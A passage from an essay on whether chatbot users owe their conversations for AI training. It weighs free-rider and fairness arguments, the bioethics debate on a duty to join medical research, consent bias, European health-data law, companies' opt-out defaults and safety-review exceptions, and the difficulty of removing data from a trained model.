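1. The person gains on balance from the scheme, even after paying her share.
2. Practically everyone would not be made worse off if people also had to meet all the other demands that fairness would put on the same footing.
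3. She is not refusing as a way of raising a legitimate moral objection to the scheme.

The elves fail the second condition. If people had to pay for every unrequested service that was worth its price, they would soon be poorer. Almost everyone does better when people pay only for what they have agreed to buy.

A duty to share conversations may also fail the second condition. Map apps learn from their users' journeys, and dating apps could learn from their users' messages. If using a product improved by other people's data were enough to create a debt, people would owe their data to every such product they used. It is doubtful that this would leave most of them better off than a rule requiring companies to ask.

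Cullity's principle also concerns people who refuse to do what a scheme requires, but the companies let users opt out, so contributing is not required. Hart and Rawls, too, were writing about schemes with rules. Simmons thinks a person can owe a fair share even if no rule has specified it. If he is right, being able to opt out does not release users from a duty to one another, but they have to work out for themselves what a fair share would be.

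### A thousand users

Suppose a system has 1,000 users. Each user who contributes data loses 1 unit, in time or privacy, and adds 3 units to a total benefit that all 1,000 share equally, whether or not they contributed. If everyone contributes, the total is 3,000, so each user receives 3 and gains 2 after subtracting the 1 unit lost. If nobody contributes, nobody receives anything.

Each user is still individually better off not contributing, because she gives up 1 to contribute and gets back 3/1,000, or 0.003. The table shows her net gain for different numbers of other contributors.

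| Other users who contribute | Her gain if she contributes | Her gain if she abstains |
|---|---|---|
| 999 | 2 | 2.997 |
| 499 | 0.5 | 1.497 |
| 0 | −0.997 | 0 |

Whatever the others do, abstaining leaves her 0.997 better off. If all 1,000 people reason this way, each ends up with 0, when each could have had 2 if all had contributed. David Hume described this problem in the 18th century. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* quotes his observation that two neighbors can easily agree to drain a meadow, but a thousand people cannot, because each looks for an excuse to leave the work to the rest.

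In this first version, an abstainer also does some harm. Each of the other 999 users loses 0.003 units, which none of them would notice, but together they lose nearly 3 units so that she can avoid losing about 1. Because more data always helps in this version, fairness requires everyone to contribute.

Now suppose the first 100 contributions produce the whole benefit of 3 for each user, and the other 900 add nothing. If everyone contributes, each user still has a net gain of 2, but 900 users have taken on a burden of 1 unnecessarily. They would do better to take turns. If each user contributes one time in ten, her average burden is 0.1 and her net gain is 2.9. A lottery that picks 100 contributors each time would give everyone the same gain on average, and it could give the developer a more representative sample than volunteers would.

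Fairness in this case requires people to take turns contributing. Klosko makes the same point about an army that needs only half of those eligible to serve. The other half can stay home, but Alicia, who is eligible, can't exempt herself, and the country should assign exemptions by something like a draft lottery. A user who always opts out because enough other people will leave the setting on is exempting themselves in the same way. But a company that asks for all 1,000 users' data is asking for ten times as much as the benefit requires.

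Simmons and Cullity seem to differ on whether people must go along with a wasteful demand. Simmons considers a town that bans evening lawn watering to keep up its water pressure, although half the residents could water without lowering it. He thinks a resident who quietly waters her lawn still acts unfairly, because her neighbors are keeping to the ban in good faith. Cullity counts wastefulness among the legitimate moral objections to a scheme, provided the person refuses in order to make that objection. The two views may be compatible, because a resident who waters in secret is not objecting to anything. One who campaigns for alternate evenings and offers to take her turn is objecting, and she claims no special privilege. The chatbot case is easier, since no common rule requires users to contribute and a person who opts out breaks no agreement with the others.

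Real systems may resemble either version of the model, depending on how quickly further conversations stop being useful.

### Does harmless use wrong anyone?

Once 100 people have contributed in the second version, another user can enjoy the improved system without leaving anyone worse off, so at first nobody seems to have grounds for complaint. Somebody has to pay for the computing time each reply uses, but what the model has learned does not wear out with use.

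Cullity argues that an act can be unfair without harming anyone. A person who sneaks into a half-empty theater hurts nobody, but he takes a privilege that would be worthless if the rest of the audience took it too. In *Fairness, Individuality, and Free Riding*, Morgan-Knapp instead argues that norms of fairness protect relationships from becoming disrespectful, and that many instances of free riding are disrespectful. He also worries that duties to contribute can push people into conventional ways of living at the expense of their individuality.

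Either account gives contributors some ground for complaint against a user who always opts out, because she relies on their leaving the setting on. But the complaint is weaker than the one against the fare dodger. Honest passengers pay because they see that the buses are worth paying for, and the fare dodger exploits their willingness. Many people whose conversations go into training may have contributed only because the setting was on by default, and may never have looked at it. The user who opts out can hardly exploit or disrespect a willingness they never had. The complaint would be stronger if contributors had knowingly taken on a burden for one another's sake.

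### Has a subscriber already paid?

A subscriber can say that she has already paid the price the company set. Cullity gives this reply some support. He regards the convention of paying the advertised price for the goods you take as a fair scheme in its own right, so someone who enjoys a time-share vacation can't refuse to pay because other members were overcharged. It seems to follow that once the subscriber has paid in full, the seller has no further claim on her. She owes her conversations under the agreement she made if the advertised terms include them, but not if the company offers the same subscription with training switched off.

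Her fee settles what she owes the company, but it doesn't obviously settle anything she owes earlier users, who receive none of it. Faden and her colleagues' argument that money can't replace a patient's data is less persuasive for chatbots, because a developer can use subscription income to hire people to write and rate replies. A subscriber's money can therefore buy some of what her conversations would have provided. But if some of it can come only from real conversations, her fee is not a full substitute.

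The free user seems more exposed to the charge of free riding because she pays no fee. But the company chose to offer its product for free, presumably for commercial reasons, and a customer who takes a free sample does not usually owe the shop anything. If she owes anyone, it is the other users. Whether either woman owes them anything depends on whether they formed a cooperative scheme.

### The debate over medical research

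Bioethicists applied these ideas to medical research before they applied them to records. In *Scientific Research Is a Moral Duty*, Harris (2005) argued that everyone benefits from living in a world where serious research goes on, and that basic fairness requires people to support it and take part. He also argued from the duty to prevent serious harm to others.

Iain Brassington's reply, *John Harris' argument for a duty to research*, separates the claim about fairness from the claim that people have a social duty to maintain the institutions that sustain them. The second claim relies less on fairness. A person might have reason to support medical research because her society needs it, even if she has never benefited from it. It would be harder to say the same of one company's chatbot, at least while people can live well without it.

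In 2009 G. Owen Schaefer, Ezekiel Emanuel and Alan Wertheimer argued that people should take part in medical research unless they have a good reason not to, which reverses the usual assumption that volunteers do more than duty requires. They reasoned that medical knowledge is a public good, available even to people who did nothing to help produce it, and that taking part in research is an important way to support it. Their argument applies less well to commercial AI. Anyone can use a published finding about Parkinson's disease, but what a company learns from conversations about the disease may stay inside a product that it can withdraw or make more expensive.

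The philosopher Hans Jonas had rejected the underlying assumption in 1969. He regarded medical progress as an optional goal, so a society that cures diseases more slowly does not wrong anyone by doing so. He gave more weight to averting disaster than to promoting a good. On that view, people would have a stronger moral reason to contribute data to prevent a catastrophe than to make a chatbot better at writing code. In a short 2005 commentary, Fritz Allhoff doubted that free riding on research is wrong in itself. Inmaculada de Melo-Martín objected in 2008 that both sides had paid too little attention to the social setting in which people would carry out the supposed duty.

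Shapshay and Pimple (2007) agreed with Harris that research is an important social good, but argued in *Participation in biomedical research is an imperfect moral duty* that he had shown only that taking part is one good thing among many. A person who spends her weekends at a food bank is already helping others, and a general duty to help doesn't require her to join a trial as well. This is a good reply to the argument from helping, but it is less effective against the argument from fairness, because someone who takes water from the well can't meet her obligation to those who maintain it by volunteering elsewhere. To resist that argument, a critic has to deny that research is the kind of scheme that creates a duty to contribute, or that its beneficiaries have accepted anything.

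*Why participating in (certain) scientific research is a moral duty*, a later contribution to the debate between Harris and Brassington, avoids the question of past benefits. It bases the duty on an agreement that people would have reason to make, since good care depends on continuous research and nobody knows what care they will need. This approach seems promising, but what each person has a duty to do depends on the terms of the agreement. The thousand users in the second version of the model would choose the rota over having everyone contribute every time, because the rota leaves each of them with 2.9 instead of 2.

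### Three kinds of fairness in a genetic database

The case for a duty to share data may be strongest in genomic medicine. A laboratory that finds a rare change in a patient's DNA often can't interpret it without comparing it with results from many thousands of other people. Britain's National Health Service began offering whole genome sequencing as part of routine care in 2018, aiming to sequence 5 million genomes in five years. *Rethinking the ethical principles of genomic medicine services* (Johnson, Slade and colleagues, 2019) argues that patients who have this test should let the service add their data to its database. The paper distinguishes three ideas that other writers often treat as one.

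Reciprocity may be direct or indirect. Direct reciprocity means giving back to a system one has benefited from, so in the case of a medical database it applies only to patients the database has helped. Indirect reciprocity means contributing to a system one may need later, so it applies to every potential patient.

The second is doing one's fair share of a collective task. Johnson and colleagues imagine Jane, whose data would make almost no difference to the database. She harms nobody by withholding it, but they think she still ought to do her share. They compare this to vaccination, where one more vaccinated person may barely affect the spread of a disease. This duty would apply to everyone, including people who never have a test.

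The third is avoiding free riding. A patient free rides if she uses the database to interpret her own result but withholds that result from it, because she benefits while leaving the burden to others. Like direct reciprocity, this applies at least to those who actually benefit.

For chatbots, indirect reciprocity and fair shares could imply a duty even for people who have never used one, which seems too broad unless the system is something everyone needs. The duties to repay and to avoid free riding apply only to users, but they are most convincing when what a person gets depends closely on what other people gave. For example, a patient can't make sense of her genome without other patients' genomes. But a chatbot can answer a question about Parkinson's disease largely from books and websites its developers used in training, and other users' conversations may have improved the answer only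 slightly. If users owe something out of gratitude for the answer, they may owe much of it to the people who wrote about the disease.

Anyone who makes the fair share argument also has to specify how much is fair. Jane's data is still useful, unlike the 900 extra contributions, because a larger genetic database allows researchers to detect rarer variants. Johnson and colleagues say that the potential benefit grows with the size of the dataset, which resembles the first version of the model. Where the benefit no longer grows with size, Jane may do her fair share by taking a turn on the rota.

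### Is sharing data an easy rescue?

A person who can save a drowning child by getting her shoes wet must do so, whether or not she has ever benefited from the child. If sharing a conversation could save someone with little sacrifice, people might have the same kind of duty to share it, even if they had never benefited from other people's contributions.

Müller (2022), in *Is there a civic duty to support medical AI development ...?*, examines whether the duty of rescue requires people to share their medical records. He takes this duty to apply in situations like accidents, where someone faces a serious loss that only immediate action by others can prevent. The rescuer must be part of the situation, able to help, and at least as well placed to do so as anyone else, without having to give up anything of comparable moral importance. Müller argues that sharing records never meets these conditions.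 Drawing on the philosopher Thomas Ploug, he points out that people share their records long before the emergency. The rescuer is the doctor who uses the AI system, or perhaps the system itself, rather than the person whose record helped to train it.

The timing seems less important than this suggests. People who give blood in March may save someone who crashes a car in April, and it would be odd to deny that they helped because they were not at the roadside. Müller considers a more developed reply, based on work by Tina Rulli and Joseph Millum, that modern rescue is a task for institutions. A witness calls an ambulance, a doctor treats the patient and a government pays for the hospital. Perhaps citizens have the job of supplying data.

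Müller's stronger objection is that even if institutions have a duty to rescue, more argument is needed to show that citizens must support them in this way. They could instead pay taxes, give blood or campaign for better research. The drowning child needs one specific thing from the person on the bank, but when there is no particular victim and there are many ways to help, the duty of rescue becomes the more general duty that Shapshay and Pimple describe, which lets people choose how they help. Unlike the appeal to fairness, the appeal to rescue also depends on making a difference, and a 101st contribution rescues nobody if 100 are enough.

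The argument does work in one kind of case. Suppose the chatbot tells the woman that a dangerous dose of her father's medicine is safe, and she notices the mistake. She may be the only person who knows about it, a report takes a minute, and the next person to ask might believe the answer. She has a strong reason to report it, and arguably a duty. But that duty would cover only the faulty reply and whatever is needed to understand it, not what she wrote about her brother, even though a rating can send the whole conversation to the company.

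### Does the data belong to everyone?

The other argument denies that patients have a right to withhold their data, so it doesn't depend on a debt or a duty to rescue. Müller describes two versions. In the first, which follows John Locke's theory of property, hospitals help create the value of medical records by collecting and organizing them, often with public money, so public institutions may use them for the public's benefit. Its supporters compare records to taxes, which citizens must pay even if they dislike some of what the government does with them. The second version comes from the legal scholar I. Glenn Cohen, who sees a database as a larger version of a doctor's memory. Doctors use what they remember about their patients to treat others, and nobody thinks that patients own those memories.

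Müller objects that patients help to produce the records too, since the raw data comes from their bodies. He adds that the Lockean argument would give private companies the same rights as public hospitals, because companies also spend heavily on collecting data and may sincerely believe that they are serving the public. Sharing data also differs from paying taxes because a leaked diagnosis can't be taken back, whereas a government can refund money it has misused. A database is not much like a doctor's memory either, because many people can search it outside the confidential relationship in which the patient spoke, and software can combine it with other data to identify her.

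Some of these objections don't fully support Müller's conclusion. When patients and hospitals produce a record together, their contributions alone don't entitle patients to veto its use or hospitals to use it however they like. Johnson and colleagues also offer a version of the argument that would be hard for companies to use. They treat a health dataset as a public resource if it covers many or all citizens, is valuable to the public and could not exist without public spending. The National Health Service's genetic database meets all three conditions.

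A company's collection of chats would probably fail the third, since private firms can build one with their own money. A user also does more to produce a chat than a patient does to produce a scan. The woman wrote her own questions and chose what to reveal about her father.

Even a successful ownership argument would not show that she has a duty to contribute. If the conversation belonged partly to the company or the public, they might be entitled to use it, but she would do nothing wrong by preferring that they didn't. Similarly, a library can lend its books without their authors' help, but this does not oblige the authors to give it manuscripts.

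## If there is a duty, is consent still needed?

A person can be wrong to refuse something and still have a right to refuse it. Someone who votes out of spite votes badly, but nobody else may change her ballot. In *A Right to Do Wrong* (1981), the philosopher Jeremy Waldron argued that rights protect people's choices in important parts of their lives, and would protect very little if they covered only correct choices. If those choices include who reads one's medical records or private conversations, a patient or chatbot user might have a duty to share her data and still be entitled to decide whether to do so.

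Some duties permit force. Governments collect taxes from people who would rather not pay, and courts summon reluctant jurors. Anyone who wants to use data without asking has to explain why sharing it should be compulsory, like paying tax, rather than left to choice, as voting usually is.

It also matters who takes the conversations. Suppose Ann owes Ben fifty dollars. A shopkeeper who takes the money from Ann's purse can't defend himself by pointing to her debt, even if he plans to spend it on something Ben would like. If chatbot users owe their conversations mostly to one another, a company needs some authority to collect them on other users' behalf.

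Faden and her colleagues largely avoided this problem by arguing that reviewing records hardly affects patients, so hospitals may do it without asking them. Other bioethicists have since relied more heavily on the duty itself.

### The case for not asking

In many countries, an ethics committee can waive consent for research on identifiable medical records if asking would be impractical, the study addresses an important question and the risk is minimal. In *Consent and the ethical duty to participate in health data research*, Ballantyne and Schaefer (2018) would drop the requirement that asking be impractical. They argue that because citizens have a duty to share their health information for research, researchers may sometimes proceed without consent even when asking would be easy. They assume a general duty to take part in research, which Schaefer had defended in 2009, and stay neutral on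 whether it comes from fairness, rescue or the support of public goods.

The change would make little difference to the largest studies, where committees already waive consent because nobody can contact a million patients. It would matter more for a study of several hundred people with a rare form of Parkinson's disease, where researchers could find everyone but might spend much of their budget doing so.

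Ballantyne and Schaefer do not think every duty to take part in research is enforceable. They agree that nobody may conscript people into a drug trial, because that would violate their bodily integrity and could seriously harm them. Analyzing a patient's record involves no such intrusion. The patient loses some control over her information, but the study does not directly change how her life goes, and they think the duty is strong enough to outweigh that loss.

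Ballantyne and Schaefer set demanding conditions for research that uses health data without individual consent. Their proposal covers only data from the public sector. Sponsors may not suppress unwelcome results, and nobody may patent or commercialize any results. Researchers must remove identifying details as far as possible and could face penalties for breaching confidentiality. Ethics committees should publish the minutes of their decisions, including rejections, and the public should be able to search a database of approved projects. Ballantyne and Schaefer also want legislatures to change the law openly, because they think broad public support has to make up for the missing individual consent.

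The call for legislation helps with the problem of the shopkeeper, since a legislature can claim authority to collect what citizens owe one another. It does less to answer Waldron, because majority support for a policy doesn't show that the choice was the majority's to make, and neighbors' approval of a study does nothing for a patient who objects to it. The conditions also exclude most of what chatbot companies do, since a company that sells access to a model trained on its users' conversations is commercializing the result.

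### Ploug's defense of consent

Two years earlier, Porsdam Mann, Savulescu and Sahakian (2016) had reached a similar conclusion from the duty of easy rescue in *Facilitating the ethical use of health data for the benefit of society*. According to Ploug's (2020) reply, *In Defence of informed consent for health record research*, they argue that sharing a record exposes the patient to little more than a small risk to privacy. They illustrate this with an estimate that an American's record has a 0.02 percent chance of being involved in a breach at a health care provider in any year. They would have ethics committees by default allow minimally risky research without consent.

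Ploug thinks people have at most an imperfect duty to contribute, for much the same reasons that Müller and others gave against the appeal to rescue. He then considers whether the state could turn this into a strict duty, as it does with taxes. He starts from the philosopher Patricia Greenspan's view that citizens pass part of their duty to help others on to the state, which may then decide how much each of them gives and who benefits. Greenspan is more cautious about contributions other than money. She thinks a country may be able to require a short period of national service, for example, but should let people choose something other than the army.

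Ploug argues that providing health records is more like service than like giving money. A record describes a particular person and researchers use it directly in a particular study, whereas a dollar reveals nothing about the person who paid it, and she can't predict what it will buy. He concludes that someone who provides a record is more responsible for the outcome than a taxpayer is, and commits herself more strongly to the cause. Similarly, he says, a person who carries explosives for terrorists is more responsible than one who gives money to an organization that supports them.

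This overstates the effect of one record. In a database of a million patients, removing one patient's record will rarely change any result. And if researchers used a patient's record without telling her, it would be odd to hold her responsible for what they found. Ploug's other point, that records are personal in a way that money is not, is stronger because it doesn't depend on how much a single record contributes.

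His argument applies only partly to chatbots. A conversation about a sick father is at least as personal as a medical record. But a company may use that conversation to improve a general-purpose model's medical answers, code and jokes, and in that respect it is closer to a tax payment. The user can't easily see herself as committed to any one result, but she also can't judge the purpose before agreeing to it, so meaningful consent is harder to obtain.

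Ploug also thinks Porsdam Mann and colleagues overlook some harms. He cites studies in which 12 to 15 percent of patients had withheld information from health care staff because they worried about privacy, which can lead to worse treatment and less reliable records. Research can also stigmatize people even when nobody's privacy has been breached. His example is a study that found people with a body mass index between 30 and 40 cost the health system about €1,400 more a year than the average person. He worries that such findings encourage hostility toward them.

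Consent does little to protect people from that last harm. The study can go ahead with other people's records, and an obese patient who refused will face the same stigma as one who agreed. Ploug suggests that people who foresee such harm can encourage researchers to redesign the project and urge others to refuse. That might work if many people did it, but most individual refusals won't prevent the harm.

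Ploug's best argument is that patients should weigh the burdens of contributing themselves. An ethics committee can judge whether a database is secure, but it doesn't know what each patient values or fears. This matters even if there is a duty to contribute, provided the duty makes exceptions for people with a good reason not to. Often only the patient knows that she has such a reason, and asking for her consent gives her a chance to act on it. Ploug is open to a system in which people consent in advance to broad kinds of research and choose to be asked separately about others.

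### Who goes missing when researchers ask

Requiring consent can make research less accurate. Suppose a hospital network has 10,000 patients on a drug. Half are well off, and 2 percent of them have a complication. The other half are poor, and 6 percent of them have it, so the true rate is 4 percent. If 90 percent of the well-off patients agree to share their records but only 30 percent of the poor ones do, the researchers get 4,500 records with 90 complications from the first group and 1,500 records with 90 complications from the second. They find 180 complications in 6,000 records, or 3 percent.

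This is consent bias. Researchers who know each patient's income can correct it by weighting the two groups equally, which gives (2 + 6)/2 = 4 percent. But weighting works only if the poor patients who agreed had complications about as often as those who refused. If patients who had a complication lost trust in the hospital and withheld their records, the data will include too few of them even after adjusting for income.

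*Opt-In and Opt-Out Consent Procedures* (De Man, Wieland-Jorna and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 15 studies of consent to the reuse of routine health records for research. Across the studies that used opt-in, 84 percent of people agreed. In the one study that used only opt-out, 96.8 percent stayed in. Under opt-in, those who agreed were more likely to be male and tended to have more education and higher incomes. The review found more of this consent bias under opt-in than under opt-out, but the comparison is weak because only two of the 15 studies used opt-out at all.

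An Australian study in the review compared opt-in and opt-out consent. The researchers needed parents' permission to link children's vaccination records with hospital records and look for side effects. When parents had to opt in, 21 percent did, whereas 95.6 percent of the children stayed in when parents could opt out. If the two groups of parents were alike, about three-quarters of them would neither opt in nor opt out, so the default would determine whether their children were included.

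Scholars disagree about how much harm consent bias does. *Waiving the consent requirement to mitigate bias in observational precision medicine research* reports Rothstein and Shoben's view that people overestimate its effects and that statistical methods can correct them, along with doubts about that view. Ploug points out that people who consent can differ from those who refuse without making a study's result wrong, and that a wrong result may never be used in clinical practice. He adds that consent bias can't create a duty to take part and at most gives a reason to enforce an existing one. Franklin Miller similarly wrote of research on records that selection bias and the difficulty of getting consent are not "in themselves" valid ethical reasons for waiving it.

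The legal scholar Barbara Evans thinks these replies take bias too lightly now that hospitals use AI. *Rules for robots, and why medical AI breaks them* (Evans, 2023) discusses software that recommends diagnoses and treatments by comparing a patient with earlier ones. The software works best for people who resemble those in its training data, much of which has come disproportionately from men of European ancestry. If members of a minority group refuse to share their records because researchers have mistreated them before, the software may give later patients from that group worse advice. Refusal may also be more reasonable for some groups, such as undocumented immigrants, who may fear that leaked data will lead to deportation.

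Evans would shift the burden from patients to the people who handle their data, who would have strict duties of care and confidentiality. American medical privacy law already works partly this way. She counts 27 ways the main federal privacy rule lets others reuse or share health data, 22 of which need no consent.

Evans's argument shows that requiring consent can harm people. It doesn't show that removing the requirement would make medical AI fair, and she acknowledges that much of the bias has other causes. For example, people who can't get care have no records to share. An unfair result also doesn't determine who should bear the burden of correcting it, since the groups most often missing from the data may also have the most to fear from being included. A hospital could try to earn their trust or offer them better protection before it stops asking for consent. Evans takes no position on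 AI outside health care.

### An objection to the purpose

Privacy technology can remove some of the reasons for refusing. In federated learning, hospitals train a shared model while each keeps its patients' records in-house. A central server sends the model to each hospital, which adjusts it using its own records and sends back only the adjustments. The server combines them and repeats the process.

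*Federated learning, ethics, and the double black box problem in medical AI* (Hatherley, Søgaard and colleagues, 2025) describes an imaginary patient who would still object. James has a history of body dysmorphia, a disorder in which people become preoccupied with flaws they see in their appearance. He learns that his hospital is using his data to train a system that rates the attractiveness of nose surgery patients on a ten-point scale, before and after their operations. James believes that impossible standards of beauty helped make him ill, and he is horrified that he is helping to reinforce them. He begins to fixate on his nose again. When he tries to withdraw his consent to data sharing, an administrator tells him the hospital never needed his consent, because it hasn't shared his data with anyone.

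James objects to the purpose, but the administrator has only answered an objection about privacy. James would still object even if the system were perfectly secure. Some people with no history of illness might object too, just as a pacifist might object to helping design a weapon even if nobody knew she had helped.

Angela Ballantyne, a co-author of this paper, made an earlier proposal with Schaefer that would give James some protection. A committee would have to find that the project served the public good, so it would reject a commercial rating system. But if surgeons wanted a free version for research on how well operations work, the committee might approve it, and James would then have no individual right to refuse. It is doubtful that he owed his data to this project at all, since a duty to help improve care need not extend to everything a hospital calls an improvement.

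But Hatherley and colleagues also note that when people learn that asking for consent takes time and money and may bias the results, many will accept less control in return for research that benefits the public. They allow that a duty to contribute might weaken the need for consent when a study is low-risk, protects privacy and serves the public interest. Whether researchers may skip consent would then depend heavily on the study's purpose. Maris, Klopotowska and colleagues (2026) also emphasize purpose in *The Ethics of Leveraging Routinely Collected Patient Data for AI Development*. Drawing on a review of 25 publications and two workshops with patients, clinicians, AI developers and others, they recommend that projects clearly define why they are reusing records, partly to build trust.

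A chatbot user may have objections like James's. An illustrator who asks a chatbot about her taxes may not mind an engineer reading the conversation, but she may mind helping a company whose image generator competes with her for work. Removing her name from the conversation would not address that objection.

### Care.data and the European Health Data Space

England has tried using medical records by default on a large scale. Under a program called care.data, the National Health Service planned to copy information from family doctors' records into a central database, which researchers and other organizations could apply to use. Patients could opt out. According to Ballantyne and Schaefer, the government believed the public would accept wider research use of records than the rules then allowed. The public did not accept it, and officials paused the program in 2014 and closed it in 2016.

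Ballantyne and Schaefer regard this kind of backlash as the most serious obstacle to their own proposal, since patients who distrust the system may avoid care or refuse to join other studies. They propose to address it with legislation, openness and public debate. Ploug, by contrast, cites an American survey about a national biobank in which 75 percent of people said they would have more trust if they were asked to consent to each use of their samples. Survey answers may not predict how people would react to repeated requests, though. Care.data shows that a right to opt out isn't enough to make people accept a program, but it failed for several reasons, so its failure doesn't show that asking each patient would have saved it.

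The European Union is now building a more ambitious system, the European Health Data Space. It is a legal framework for sharing electronic health records across member states, both for treating patients and for what the law calls secondary use, which includes research, policymaking and training AI. According to *D8.1 Guideline for Health Data Access Bodies on implementing opt-out* (Misek, Bencze and colleagues, 2026), a nonbinding guide for the national bodies that will run secondary use, those bodies can grant researchers and companies permits to use people's records by default. Anyone may opt out at any time without giving a reason, and may later change their mind.

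A country can override an opt-out only if it has passed a law allowing it. Only a public body or an EU institution may then request the data for certain public purposes, and only if it can't get equivalent data in time by other means. The national bodies must report every two years on how often they have used the exception.

The opt-out also doesn't apply to anonymized data, to projects that already had permits when the person opted out, or to collections that operate under separate laws, such as some cancer registries. A patient who receives care in two countries has to opt out in each.

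Most of this has yet to begin. According to the European Commission's *European Health Data Space Regulation (EHDS)*, the regulation entered into force in March 2025, and the Commission has until March 2027 to adopt several sets of detailed rules. Secondary use starts in March 2029 for most kinds of data and in March 2031 for the rest, including genomic data. Consistent with that schedule, Redacción Médica's *Europa aprueba el uso de la identidad digital* (2026) reported in September that a new Commission regulation on digital identity for cross-border records will become binding on March 26, 2029. It will be years before anyone knows how many Europeans opt out or how often governments override those opt-outs.

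The European law treats contributing as the norm, as Ballantyne and Schaefer would like, but lets people refuse for any reason, including James's. Lawmakers could adopt this arrangement whether or not they believed in a duty. People who use the data must work in secure computing environments from which they can't download personal data, and the law forbids them to use the data for marketing or for decisions that would harm the people it describes. No single law contained comparable rules before care.data began.

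### What chatbot companies treat as agreement

Chatbot companies also rely on defaults. King and colleagues studied six American developers, starting with each company's main privacy policy as of May 2025 and following its links to more specific policies. They also opened an account with each chatbot to find the notices that new users see. They coded the documents by hand, using categories based mainly on California's privacy law, and a second team member checked each person's coding. They did not use language models for this because they thought the models were too unreliable.

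In nearly every case, the main policy left out practices that other documents described. The researchers had to read six documents to understand what OpenAI did with chats. They list Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI as offering a way to opt out of training, although they say elsewhere in the paper that Google's route isn't clear. They found no clearly stated way to opt out at Amazon or Meta.

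Policies show what companies reserve the right to do, which may be more than they actually do. Policies also change often. Anthropic, for example, switched from opt-in to opt-out while the study was in press. OpenAI's disclosure about its users' images indicates that the company still relied on an opt-out in September 2026.

King and colleagues found that AI companies generally exclude business customers' data from training unless the customer agrees to include it, while other users have to opt out. If broad participation were important enough to create a duty to contribute, businesses would presumably share that duty, and many of them use these systems heavily. The companies' willingness to do without their data suggests that the difference in treatment has more to do with bargaining power than with a duty.

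Companies also differed in how they treated children, who cannot legally consent. Microsoft said it didn't train on chats from signed-in users under 18. Google used teenagers' chats only if they opted in. Meta and OpenAI allowed teenagers to have accounts and stated no separate rule for them, so King and colleagues inferred that both probably trained on teenagers' chats by default.

An adult who leaves a setting on hasn't necessarily agreed to anything either. Evans cites a survey in which 97 percent of Americans remembered agreeing to a company's privacy policy, but only 9 percent said they had read the policies they agreed to. The figures for the Australian parents suggest how large the gap between not objecting and agreeing can be. They don't transfer directly to chatbots, but a company can't assume that the people who left its setting on would have opted in.

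The case for including users' conversations in AI training by default depends partly on whether users have a duty to share them. If they do, the default saves them the trouble of doing what they should do anyway, and an easy opt-out protects those with reasons to refuse. If they don't, the company is benefiting from their inattention. It would be circular to defend the default by appealing to the duty and then cite the number of people who left the setting on as evidence that they accept the duty.

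### When safety overrides a refusal

Anthropic makes two exceptions for users who have turned training off. Its 2025 consumer terms allowed it to train on conversations that users gave feedback on and on those flagged for safety review. Under those terms, it could use flagged conversations to detect harmful content, enforce its policies and advance its safety research. Its help page is narrower and mentions only its internal safety models.

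Users at least choose to give feedback, but a person who complains about one sentence hasn't obviously agreed to share the twenty others that go with it. A notice beside the feedback button could largely solve this.

Using a flagged conversation despite the user's refusal is a clearer case of overriding consent, and companies usually justify it as protection from misuse. Banks check payments for fraud without asking each customer, because customers have no right to use the bank to defraud one another. An AI company may likewise check whether someone is using its product to plan a poisoning, and it needs real examples to know whether its checks work.

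If a company can override people's refusal to share flagged conversations, most of the people it overrides may have done nothing wrong. Suppose that 100 in every million conversations are dangerous, and that a classifier catches 90 percent of them while wrongly flagging 0.5 percent of the harmless ones. It will flag 90 dangerous conversations and about 5,000 harmless ones, so about 98 percent of the flagged conversations will be harmless. The people who wrote them might include a novelist researching a murder, a nurse, or a woman who asked what dose of her father's medicine would be dangerous. Their chats are useful for correcting the classifier, but they may also be among the most sensitive the company holds.

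This limits what can justify the exception, though it doesn't make the exception wrong. Protecting others could justify reviewing a flagged chat and using it to correct the classifier, if the company has no less intrusive way to do so. It is harder to see how it would justify using the chat for anything the company calls safety research. Under the European health law, a government that wants to override a refusal must first pass a law setting out conditions and then report on how it uses its power. Anthropic writes its own exception and decides which conversations fall under it.

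### Why refusing later is harder

People who take part in medical research can usually withdraw, but a chatbot user can't easily withdraw a conversation from a model that has already learned from it.

The reason lies in how training works. At each step, the program makes the adjustment

new numbers = old numbers − step size × gradient,

where the gradient gives the direction in which the error on the current text grows fastest. The gradient depends on the old numbers as well as on the text. If the woman's conversation changed the numbers slightly at step 1,000, the program calculated every later adjustment from a slightly different starting point. Even a developer who had recorded the exact adjustment at step 1,000 couldn't remove her influence by subtracting it at the end, because its effects would have spread through all the steps that followed.

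The sure way to remove a conversation is to go back to a copy of the model saved before step 1,000 and repeat the rest of the training without that conversation. For a large model, this could cost a great deal of money for one person's chat. Researchers have developed cheaper methods meant to make a model behave as if it had never been trained on certain data, but it is hard to check that no influence of the data remains.

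King and colleagues report that the US Federal Trade Commission has demanded more, requiring three companies to delete both the personal information they used to train AI systems and the algorithms. That remedy makes sense when a company had no right to most of its training data, but it would be disproportionate when one user changes her mind, especially if other people depend on the model.

One conversation usually has little effect on a large model, so its lasting influence may not matter much to a user if the model can't repeat what she wrote. It would matter more to someone like James, who objects to having helped at all. Either way, a user can effectively refuse only before training begins, so it is more important that she knows about the choice in time. Blood donors also can't take their blood back after a transfusion, but clinics ask for their consent before drawing it.

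### What European law allows

American law does little to restrict training on chats. King and colleagues point out that the United States has no general federal consumer privacy law, and that even California's law, the strictest state law they found, does not prohibit companies from collecting personal data.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation requires a company to have a legal basis for using personal data, and consent is only one option. De Man and colleagues explain that consent under the regulation must be specific, informed, freely given, and expressed through a clear statement or action. Leaving a company's default setting unchanged doesn't meet that standard.

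Companies can instead rely on their "legitimate interests", as Anthropic did in the policy revision that Wheeler examined. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, accepted in a December 2024 opinion that this could be a lawful basis for developing AI models. A company must still identify a lawful and specific interest, show that it needs the personal data for it, and show that the interests and rights of the people concerned do not outweigh its own. This assessment takes into account what those people could reasonably expect, so a company weakens its case if it hides its use of chats in a sixth document.

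The regulation generally prohibits companies from processing health information unless they have an ordinary legal basis and also meet a further condition, such as explicit consent. A conversation about a father's Parkinson's disease contains health information about someone who never used the chatbot. A company's legitimate interest in training does not by itself permit it to use that information.

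People can also object when a company relies on legitimate interests. They have to give grounds relating to their own situation, and the company must then stop unless it has compelling reasons to continue. In practice, a simple opt-out is easier for users than making this kind of objection.

These tests don't determine whether the user owes anyone her conversation. A company can have a lawful interest in a chat that she has no duty to share, just as a newspaper may lawfully print a photograph that its subject had no duty to pose for. A stricter law wouldn't show that there is no duty, either. If Europe required opt-in consent for all AI training, a user who cared about later patients might still have good reason to agree.

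## Are AI companies enough like a health system for the argument to carry over?

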